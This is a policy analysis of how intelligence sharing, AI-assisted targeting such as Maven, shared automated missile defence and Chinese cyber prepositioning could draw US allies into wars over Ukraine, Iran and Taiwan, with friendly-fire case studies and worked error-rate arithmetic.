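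Whether sharing a ranked list of targets makes an ally a party to war could depend on how the list is used. It resembles a briefing if the partner's officers sift it for days, but a set of coordinates if the system updates it every minute and sends it straight to missile crews.

Other lawyers disagree with both tests. Christopher Greenwood, a former judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote that intelligence support does not make a state a party, and IRSEM, a French military research institute, took a similar view. But Opinio Juris' *U.S. and Allied Involvement in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) argued that significant intelligence support is enough, and that NATO states had therefore already joined the war in Ukraine. Because lawyers disagree so widely, an adversary can find a legal argument for treating almost any supplier of intelligence as an enemy.

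### What the United States supplied to Ukraine

Washington published Russia's invasion plans before the war and gave Kyiv highly sensitive intelligence. Jones (2026) notes that many practitioners and scholars considered the disclosures a revolution in intelligence sharing. In March 2022, after members of Congress complained that Ukraine was not getting real-time targeting data, the White House changed its guidance to speed up sharing. By mid-April the United States was reportedly providing data for attacks on Russian forces in Donbas and Crimea, according to *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* (2022).

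American intelligence helped Ukraine move its air defences before Russian strikes and find the mobile headquarters of Russian generals. It also confirmed the identity and location of the cruiser *Moskva*, which Ukraine then sank. American officials said they had not known that Ukraine would attack the ship, and the Pentagon denied taking part in targeting decisions. Schmitt concluded that if states had supplied intelligence for specific attacks, as reported, they had "arguably" become parties to the war.

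Much of the targeting work used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir later built for Project Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system combines satellite images, radar and other data on one map and marks possible targets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in Germany to locate Russian forces. A New York Times investigation in March 2025 described American and Ukrainian officers in Wiesbaden choosing targets together, with the Americans supplying coordinates for rocket strikes. They called the targets "points of interest" so that officials could deny passing on targets. A European intelligence chief told the newspaper that his NATO counterparts had become "part of the kill chain".

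The label would make no difference under either test. If the newspaper's account is right, the United States was probably a co-party from 2022, although Ukrainians fired the weapons.

Maven's contribution is hard to separate from that of the satellites, analysts and rockets. The software's main advantage was speed. Figures from the corps, which Bloomberg published in 2024, suggest that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow.

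In March 2025, NATO completed its purchase of a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. Members decide by consensus whether to start an operation, but this does not give each of them a veto over every strike. A government that sends data to the command could therefore contribute to a strike that it never specifically considered.

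### Washington's limits and the pause of March 2025

The Biden administration refused to impose a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. According to the New York Times, it also barred officers in Wiesbaden from sharing the locations of Russia's top military leaders and, at first, from identifying targets on Russian soil. It relaxed the second rule in May 2024, when Russia attacked towards Kharkiv from across the border. That November it allowed strikes with longer-range American missiles in Russia's Kursk region. In 2025, the Financial Times reported, the Trump administration helped Ukraine plan the route, altitude and timing of drone attacks on energy facilities deep inside Russia.

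Washington also used intelligence to put pressure on Kyiv. It stopped sharing on 5 March 2025, days after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in public, and resumed on 11 March when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. In *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, GZERO Media expected the pause to cripple Ukraine's ability to track Russian troops and defend its cities against missiles. Galeotti explained in *Trump's pausing of intelligence sharing will hit Ukraine hard* that the effect would be quick because Ukraine could stockpile ammunition but not intelligence. That week, Russian forces retook much of the territory Ukraine held in Kursk, although their offensive had begun before the pause.

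In October 2025 a NATO official told RBC-Ukraine that the United States was sharing more intelligence than ever. A month later, media reports said that Washington had threatened to halt sharing again if Kyiv rejected its peace plan. A NATO official suggested that commercial providers could replace some of the American intelligence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's allies considering actions in case US stops sharing intelligence with Kyiv* (2025). In January 2026 President Macron said that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. A supplier that fears entrapment can restrain its ally unusually quickly by withholding intelligence, and that power gives the recipient good reason to fear abandonment.

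### Why Russia did not attack the suppliers

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin threatened that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. In September 2024 he in effect argued that NATO countries would become co-parties to the war if they let Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles into Russia. He said this would put them "at war with Russia", because Ukraine needed NATO's satellite data and NATO personnel to program the missiles. After Washington permitted the strikes, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. It then fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro rather than at a NATO country.

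Russia's actions against the suppliers were more limited. It bombed weapons deliveries inside Ukraine, and Western officials blamed it for sabotage in Europe, including parcels that caught fire at freight depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. It came closest to open combat with the suppliers in encounters with their intelligence-gathering aircraft. In September 2022 a Russian pilot fired at a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. The BBC later reported that he had misunderstood an order from the ground and that his missile missed. Six months later a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone, which crashed into the sea.

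Nuclear deterrence is one explanation for why Russia preferred deniable sabotage to an open attack on a NATO member. An open attack could have started a war with three nuclear powers. But Finland and Sweden also sent weapons to Ukraine in 2022, before they had a NATO guarantee, and Russia did not attack them either.

Western governments also increased their help gradually. They began with short-range weapons and added others after seeing how Moscow responded, so no single step gave Putin an obvious occasion to retaliate. It is hard to test whether the gradual pace mattered, because nobody knows whether Russia would have tolerated faster help.

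Russia may also have held back because its army was struggling in Ukraine and could not take on another enemy. This explanation fits the Finnish and Swedish cases better than deterrence does, and it suggests that Russia might be less restrained if the war in Ukraine ended. All three explanations are probably partly true, but the last gives little reason to expect Chinese restraint in a war over Taiwan, since China would start with fresh forces and with allied sensors already within range.

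### Iran's attacks on host states in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours Iran had attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, according to The New Arab. *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (Anthony, 2026) lists American bases that Iran struck in the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Jordan and Iraq. Iran denied attacking Oman and blamed Israel, but in July its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed radars there (*Iran escalates attacks on US bases in Gulf states*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). The same month Iranian state media reported attacks on an early-warning antenna in Qatar and a Patriot battery in Kuwait (*Iran Targets US Bases in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, and Jordan*, DeCamp, 2026).

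| Host | What it had permitted | What Iran hit, or said it hit |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | A regional hub for US Central Command | Al Udeid Air Base and an early-warning antenna |
| United Arab Emirates | An American air base, though it said in January that it would not allow attacks on Iran from its territory | Al Dhafra Air Base, a gas complex and a hotel |
| Saudi Arabia | American troops and aircraft, with a similar assurance to Iran in January | American bases and a pipeline |
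| Bahrain | The headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet | The headquarters and fuel depots |
| Kuwait | American troops and aircraft | Ali Al Salem Air Base and a Patriot battery |
| Jordan | American forces on its air bases | Fuel and ammunition stores at Prince Hassan Air Base |
| Iraq | American forces, including some in the Kurdistan region | American bases |
| Oman | American access to some facilities, while it mediated between Washington and Tehran | Radars |

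Iran told the UN it was acting in self-defence. Its officials said any territory or airspace that supported the aggressors was a legitimate target (Redaelli and Bultrini, *Gulf States and Iran*, 2026). The timing of its attacks partly supports this explanation. In July Iran said it had stopped attacking American allies because American strikes had stopped (Al-Monitor, *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire*, 2026). It attacked bases in several countries again in September after another American bombardment (Al-Monitor, *Iran attacks US targets despite Trump threats*, 2026).

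Iran's attacks on civilian sites are harder to justify as self-defence. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) treats the bases as American military targets but finds no legal defence for hitting the gas complex, the pipeline or the hotel. Iran may have wanted to make the war so damaging for Gulf governments that they would press Washington to end it.

It is also unclear how far the Americans used the Gulf bases in their attacks. Redaelli and Bultrini note that public evidence does not always show where a strike began. They think Iran could lawfully hit a base used to launch attacks, but that such use would not necessarily make the host a party to the war. The host might become one, they add, if it supplied targeting data or helped plan strikes. They cite a 2022 report by international experts, who did not consider Belarus a party merely because Russia had invaded Ukraine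 from its territory. In 2003, however, the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as co-parties against Iraq, partly because they had let American forces attack from their territory.

According to Anthony, Milanovic thought that the Gulf bases were largely not used to attack Iran, so the host countries could seek help in repelling Iranian strikes. Anthony replies that an overseas US base is partly an extension of the United States, and that treating it as a neutral victim helps Washington draw more countries into a war it started.

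Britain tried to separate defensive from offensive help. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* reports that Britain first refused to let American forces use its bases, then on 1 March allowed "specific and limited defensive action" against Iranian missile facilities involved in attacks on the region. A suspected Iranian drone hit the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus that month. The distinction may matter in law, but it doesn't change what Iran loses in a strike.

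The hosts continued military cooperation after the attacks. *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that the attacks had badly shaken Gulf confidence in American protection. But Gulf states also began to build closer defence ties with one another, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iran's campaign against US bases is forging a new Gulf defense* (2026), and *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact around the start of December. Saudi aircraft also reportedly carried out secret strikes on launch sites in Iran. Hosting had thus entangled Saudi Arabia in a war it had tried to stay out of, even though no treaty required it to fight.

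### How AI changes the ally's position

AI lets a small staff find many more targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the roughly 2,000-person targeting team in the 2003 Iraq war. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets for the campaign in Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

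When an officer asks an ally to locate one bridge, the ally can ask why. An automated system might instead combine a Japanese radar track, an American satellite image and a signal intercepted by Australia, none of which could identify the target on its own. The allies would know they had sent data, but not which strike it was used for.

If party status depends on knowledge, an ally that never learned how its partner used the data might not be a co-party, which would give governments a reason not to ask. Milanovic's rule on deliberate ignorance limits this incentive in cases of complicity. A government that connects its radars to a targeting system must already know the system's general purpose, but the law does not settle whether that knowledge is enough to make it a co-party.

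A large volume of targets also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a system correctly identified 95% of 1,000 targets and nobody checked, it would recommend 50 wrong ones. *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* argues that the country receiving intelligence has a duty to verify it, but a supplier could still face political blame, and perhaps legal responsibility if it knew the checks were poor.

An ally could insist on reviewing strikes that used its data. Reviewing 1,000 strikes a day at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, or eleven officers on eight-hour shifts. The ally could afford the staff, but a mobile missile launcher might move during the review. The ally could instead exclude certain areas or types of target in advance, as Washington did in Ukraine. It could also require a record of how the system used its data, which would help it investigate a mistake but not prevent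 one.

### Allied data in a war over Taiwan

Japan has a radar station on Yonaguni, and since 2022 Japanese and American analysts have worked together at Yokota Air Base on information from drones and other sources. Australia and the United States jointly run Pine Gap, a large intelligence base near Alice Springs. The Philippines signed an agreement with Washington in November 2024 on sharing classified military information, and the country also lets American forces use several sites in northern Luzon, close to Taiwan.

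Routine sharing under agreements like these would not make any of the three a party to a war. But if American and Chinese forces were fighting and the Yonaguni station sent live tracks of Chinese ships to an American missile unit, Japan would probably become a co-party under Wentker and colleagues' test, and under Schmitt's too if it meant to assist the attacks. Australia could also become a co-party by sending a warning. If Pine Gap detected a Chinese missile launch and its staff alerted the American ship in danger, they would be helping to defeat a specific attack.

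The Philippines might not become a party to the war if American forces operated their own sensors there without involving Manila. But Iran's attacks suggest that this might not protect it. A Chinese commander losing ships would care more about what a radar could detect than who had authorised it.

Taiwan's disputed status complicates the law. If Taiwan were not a state, as Beijing maintains, a war between Beijing and Taipei alone would not be an international armed conflict. An ally that sent targeting data only to Taipei would not become a party to a separate war with China unless its own acts amounted to armed force. Wentker and colleagues doubt that supplying data for an airstrike would always amount to armed force. Beijing's position could therefore make it harder to call an ally such as Japan a co-party. It would also let Beijing deny that other countries had any right to defend Taiwan.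 Once American forces were fighting China, there would be a war between states whatever Taiwan's status, and data sent to the Americans could make an ally a party to it.

In Ukraine, Washington decided to add each new kind of help. Around Taiwan, much of the data would already be flowing when fighting began, so allied governments might first have to decide whether to stop sharing it. Japanese radar tracks could be guiding American missiles while Japan's cabinet was still debating whether the law allowed it to fight. Stopping the data would reduce the risk of entrapment but could blind American forces within minutes, which Washington would see as abandonment. As with the use of bases, the allies could agree in peacetime which data they would keep sharing, though if China found out, it might plan to strike the sensors first.

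## Automated engagement in shared air and missile defence

An ally whose radar helps the United States find a Chinese ship might have hours to object, but it has minutes at most if the radar is helping to stop an incoming missile. Air and missile defences therefore rely on software and on permission to fire that leaders give in advance. A shared defence could draw a government into a war before its leaders have decided whether to join, or it could shoot at the wrong target.

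### From radar return to launch

Most defence networks go through the same six steps. The ground-based Patriot and the ship-based Aegis, two American systems that allies also use, can carry out nearly all of these steps automatically if their operators choose that mode.

| Step | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A satellite sees the heat of a launch, or a radar receives an echo | Almost nothing |
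| Track | Software joins successive echoes into a path and predicts where the object is going | Correct obvious errors |
| Identification | Software compares the object's speed, height and route with known types, and asks aircraft for a coded reply | Check the label and change it if necessary |
| Assignment | Software ranks the threats and picks a battery to deal with each | Accept or override the choice |
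| Authority to fire | A commander approves the shot, or the target meets conditions that a commander set in advance | Decide now, or have decided earlier |
| Launch | The battery fires, and a radar guides the interceptor | Press the button or, in automatic mode, stop the shot |

Identification is usually the hardest step. A coded exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF) can show that an aircraft is friendly, but a failure to reply does not prove that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder.

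Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate commander or an automated system authority in advance to fire under stated conditions. American forces have standard orders for this. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could be shot down.

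The U.S. Army (2020) manual on air and missile defence places control over firing under the joint force commander's directives and allows it to be delegated to lower levels. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an American base commander with delegated authority may defend the base independently or as part of a wider network. Many of these bases are on allied soil.

### One ally's radar and another's missile

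When one country's sensor guides another country's missile, the owner of the launcher normally decides whether to fire. The owner of the sensor can only refuse to supply data, and the value of that veto depends on how closely the two systems are linked. An ally's radar may only point the battery's radar towards the target. It may also supply the track on which the battery fires, before the battery's own radar takes over. In the closest arrangement, "engage on remote", outside sensors supply the track until the interceptor hits. The United States tested this in December 2018. An ally that cut off its data halfway through such an engagement would probably waste the shot and let the missile through.

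Allied units generally keep their national rules and their right of self-defence, even when an American officer coordinates the air defence. A government can delegate authority within such rules. Since 2005, for example, Japanese law has allowed the defence minister, under procedures the prime minister has approved, to order the armed forces in advance to destroy missiles falling towards Japan.

Deciding whether to intercept a missile heading for American territory is harder for Japan. In 2017 its defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, told parliament that a North Korean missile attack on Guam could create a "survival-threatening situation" under the 2015 security law. But the cabinet would have to declare such a situation, and the missile would pass Japan within minutes.

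### A budget of 400 seconds

A missile averaging 2 km per second takes 400 seconds to fly 800 km, roughly the distance from Fuzhou on the Chinese coast to Okinawa. The other figures in this time budget are illustrative.

| Event | Seconds after launch |
|---|---|
| A satellite has detected the launch and sent a warning | 50 |
| Radar has a reliable track and a predicted point of impact | 110 |
| Software has assigned a battery | 130 |
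| Last moment to fire | 270 |
| The interceptor reaches the missile | 360 |
| The missile lands, if nothing has stopped it | 400 |

People have 140 seconds to check the identification, approve the shot and fire. If they want to see whether one interceptor has missed before firing another, they need about 20 seconds to judge the result and another 90 for the second interceptor's flight, which leaves 30 seconds to decide on the first shot. Firing two interceptors at once would give them back the full 140 seconds, but would use up their stock twice as fast.

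A duty officer with an open line could speak to an ally's duty officer in that time, but neither could convene a cabinet. In 1958, by contrast, Washington had weeks to argue with Taipei. A missile fired at Taiwan from 200 km away would arrive in about half the time. Unless every step went faster, the software would assign a battery too late for it to fire.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but some of the crew took it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

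The US Navy's inquiry mainly blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The software had the right data, but the ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive readings during the battle. Giving a person the power to stop a shot provides little protection if that person misreads the display.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew, after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Register (2004), the British inquiry blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology. It also found that the Patriot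 crew had about a minute to decide. In April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, identified three shortfalls. The identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Different defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were also "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software. This reliance on automation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*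 (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

### Why a low error rate still gives mostly false alarms

In the 30 days the board examined, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Software could recognise every enemy missile and still mislabel a small share of friendly aircraft as hostile.

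| Friendly aircraft per enemy missile | Share of friendly aircraft mislabelled | False alarms per real missile | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 98% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

When friendly aircraft outnumber real threats by 4,000 to 1, software that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft still raises four false alarms for every real threat. The Patriots had a much lower error rate, shooting down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. But because they engaged only nine enemy missiles, nearly one in five of their targets was friendly.

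The last row describes a heavy attack, in which the same software is almost always right when it raises an alarm. Automatic fire is therefore most reliable once a large war has begun. Before a war there are no enemy missiles, so every alarm is false. A crisis over Taiwan could go from no attack to a heavy one within minutes, and commanders would have to decide when to switch to automatic fire while they knew least about the situation.

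### Friendly fire since 2024

Newer equipment has not solved the identification problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found repeated failures in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network that joins ships and aircraft. The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire until almost five minutes after someone radioed "stop shooting at us".

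During the war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, American time. All six crew survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that air defences in Kuwait, a US ally, had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)).

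A US official told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three F-15Es, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Many people had at first suspected a ground-based system such as Patriot. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) examines unconfirmed videos that seem to show a fighter attacking at close range. If so, a human pilot made the mistake three times, and the case is evidence about poor coordination between allies rather than automation.

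An American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and the F-16's pilot ejected safely. Central Command called this "incorrect targeting", the term the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The military is still investigating.

An interceptor can also do harm without hitting a friendly aircraft. On 9 March an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people, and Washington and Bahrain blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that American forces operated the interceptor and that its explosion caused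 most of the damage.

Caution also carries risks. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait after radar failed to detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A unit that has just failed to detect an attack has good reason to fire more readily afterwards, which makes friendly fire more likely.

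### Rules and networks in 2026

The main American rule on automation is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It exempts some defensive systems from its special senior review, including operator-supervised systems that protect crewed bases and ships from sudden or very heavy attacks. The directive binds only American forces, so an ally on the same network may have stricter or looser rules.

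The United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing warning data on North Korean missiles in real time in December 2023. The data pass between Tokyo and Seoul through American systems. Each country learns where a missile came from and where it is likely to land, but cannot use the links to fire another's interceptors. This suits Seoul, which in 2017 ruled out joining an American missile-defence network. The same links could carry data on Chinese missiles, though the three governments set them up for North Korean ones.

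NATO has gone much further. Its supreme commander in Europe directs a joint air and missile defence under plans and rules members agree on beforehand. A radar in Turkey supports American interceptors in Romania and Poland. Members still make some decisions themselves, such as whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner. In September 2025 Dutch F-35s helped to destroy Russian drones over Poland, and no wider fighting followed. NATO's airspace doctrine now makes Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, the standard for aircraft entering an operation. It is harder to jam or imitate than the version that failed in 2003, but it still needs working equipment.

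Golden Dome, the US missile shield that Trump ordered in 2025, would leave even less time to decide if it included the planned interceptors in space. These would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, usually within a few minutes of launch. Nobody can be sure where a missile will land until its engine stops, so the system might have to fire before anyone knew whether the target was Japan, Guam or empty ocean.

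Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has proposed a layered defence called "Taiwan Dome", or T-Dome, to improve how the island detects and intercepts attacks. It is part of a special defence budget of $40 billion (Mita, Utsumi and Walker, 2026, *Taiwan, China and the Dangerous Geometry of Deterrence*). T-Dome would work better with warnings from American satellites and ships. But under some lawyers' tests, those warnings might make the United States a party to a war before the American president had decided to defend Taiwan.

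### Joining a war and starting one

Suppose Chinese missiles are flying towards an American carrier, and the network assigns one to a Japanese destroyer because the destroyer has the best shot. If the destroyer fires automatically, Japan has used force to defend the United States before its cabinet has met. The software has made no error, so better identification would not prevent this. Japan could instead configure the network to assign its ships only missiles heading for Japanese territory until the cabinet decides. The Americans might then lose a carrier that an ally could have saved, and would probably regard this as abandonment. Missiles aimed at American bases in Japan would not raise this problem.

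A mistaken shot could also start a war that neither side had chosen. During a blockade of Taiwan, a crew might take a Chinese patrol aircraft or an airliner for an attacker and fire on it. If a Taiwanese battery fired at a target tracked by American sensors, Beijing could not easily tell whether Taiwan or the United States had made the decision, and might blame both. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* predicts that the risk of escalation will lead American leaders to restrict fully autonomous weapons in a blockade to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines.

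Past accidents suggest that governments can usually stop short of war after a mistake if they want to. Iran said the United States had shot down its airliner deliberately in 1988, but it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later and did not widen the war. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane, and China released the American crew after 11 days of diplomacy. Neither accident happened while Chinese and American forces were preparing to fight each other. If they were, each side might take a mistake for the start of an attack and have no time to check.

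### The case for automation

A defence that requires human approval for each shot may fail against a large salvo. An operator who needed 15 seconds per approval could approve nine shots in the 140 seconds of the worked example, so a salvo of 30 missiles would overwhelm one operator. Automation also worked well against real missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success in the nine engagements, and none of the missiles caused damage.

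Intercepting a missile is also less escalatory than bombing the launcher, which would probably be on the Chinese mainland. A successful defence gives leaders less to avenge. In April 2024 Iran sent more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel to destroy nearly all of them. President Biden urged restraint, and Israel replied with a small strike. This only delayed war between the two countries, which had broken out by June 2025. But a strong defence can look threatening, because a state that expects to stop most of its enemy's missiles may be more willing to strike first.

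Sharing sensors could make automatic fire safer. If two radars each mislabelled 0.1% of friendly aircraft and their errors were unrelated, both would mislabel the same aircraft only one time in a million. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, firing only when both radars classified a target as hostile would reduce false alarms from 80% of all alarms to about 0.4%. But errors are often related, because a broken transponder or a failed data link can cause every radar to mislabel the same aircraft. The rule would also let more missiles through. If each radar recognised 95% of enemy missiles, both would recognise only about 90% of them, so in a salvo of 30 the defenders would hold fire against three missiles instead of one or two.

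## Chinese intrusions into allied infrastructure and the spread of a Taiwan crisis

A crisis over Taiwan could also spread to an ally through cyberattacks on the computers that run its ports and power stations. American agencies have found Chinese hackers prepositioning in US networks, which means gaining and keeping hidden access in peacetime so they can disrupt the networks in a crisis. Australia has found a similar case but has not publicly named the state responsible. Cyberattacks have seldom led to war, but most of the evidence comes from peacetime.

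### What Volt Typhoon did

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that it first described in May 2023. The fullest official account is the February 2024 advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, issued it with the NSA, the FBI and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The American agencies had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the mainland and in territories such as Guam. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

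The American agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. The hackers took passwords and details of the networks, then did little except return to check that they still had access. In one case they probably copied a victim's password database from three servers over four years. Some victims were small organisations that supplied essential services to larger ones or to important places. The hackers also looked for ways to move from office computers to the systems that run machinery, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system.

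The group was hard to find because it used little malicious software. It usually entered through flaws in internet-facing equipment, then logged in with real employees' accounts and used programs already on the network.

The agencies inferred the purpose from this behaviour, and the same access could also be used for spying. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes Volt Typhoon as a long-running espionage campaign that analysts believe was also preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. The link to Taiwan rests partly on geography, because Guam has large American air and naval bases that would support Taiwan's defence. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Attacks on civilian services such as water and health care could also hamper an American military response, according to *Volt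 Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024).

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies responsibility. When Australia's intelligence chief accused Chinese hackers in November 2025, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the charge "unfounded" and "politically motivated", according to heise online's *Australia*.

At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The newspaper's anonymous sources called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in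 *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. If the sources' account is right, the Chinese officials may have wanted to warn Washington about the consequences of defending Taiwan.

Washington has had trouble removing the hackers. In early 2024 it announced that it had disabled a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity. In August 2026 it disrupted another China-backed campaign, which had used hijacked devices for years against key industries and federal agencies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Two months later, researchers described Silent Train, a newer Volt Typhoon network whose hijacked devices change rapidly. The group has used it to infiltrate hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*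 (Kapko, 2026). The operation lasted three years and also affected Energy Department facilities, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Confirmed intrusions and warnings in other countries

In November 2025 Mike Burgess, head of the Australian intelligence agency ASIO, warned that Volt Typhoon had been "probing our critical infrastructure", according to Insurance Journal (2025), but he did not describe a successful break-in. In June 2026 he described a confirmed break-in, in which state hackers entered the network of an Australian infrastructure provider and obtained the logins of some of the people defending it. ASIO assessed that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, but Burgess did not name their country, according to Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure*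 (2026).

Australian authorities responded to 1,524 cyber incidents in the year to June 2026, none of which cut off an essential system, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). This is only limited reassurance, because successful prepositioning would cause no disruption before a crisis and might never be counted.

| Country | What its government has confirmed | What is less certain |
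|---|---|---|
| Japan | Police linked more than 200 attacks from 2019 to 2024 to a group they suspect is Chinese, which mainly sought security and technology secrets | Press reports that Chinese military hackers got deep into Japan's defence networks in 2020 |
| Singapore | A group called UNC3886 entered parts of all four main telecoms networks but did not disrupt services | Security companies' view that the group is Chinese, and a press report that Volt Typhoon broke into the operator Singtel in 2024 |
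| Netherlands | Chinese state hackers put spying software on a military research network in 2023 | Whether such hackers have prepared to disrupt Dutch infrastructure |

Most of the confirmed findings in the table concern spying. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in June 2026 that hostile states were behind three-quarters of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure does not show how many of the attackers were Chinese or how many were preparing for sabotage. The Australian case is the clearest public evidence of prepositioning in an allied country outside the United States.

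### How a crisis could spread

Widening a conflict to new places or countries is called horizontal escalation. A cyberattack could cause it in four steps:

1. China blockades Taiwan, and the United States begins sending fuel and ammunition through a Japanese port.
2. Chinese hackers shut down the port's cargo system and the local power supply to delay the ships without firing a missile.
3. Homes and hospitals lose power too, and the Japanese government has to decide who did it and whether it was an armed attack.
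4. If Tokyo and Washington decide that it was, the United States must act under its treaty with Japan. Japan could also use force in its own defence, without the "survival-threatening situation" that it would need in order to help another country.

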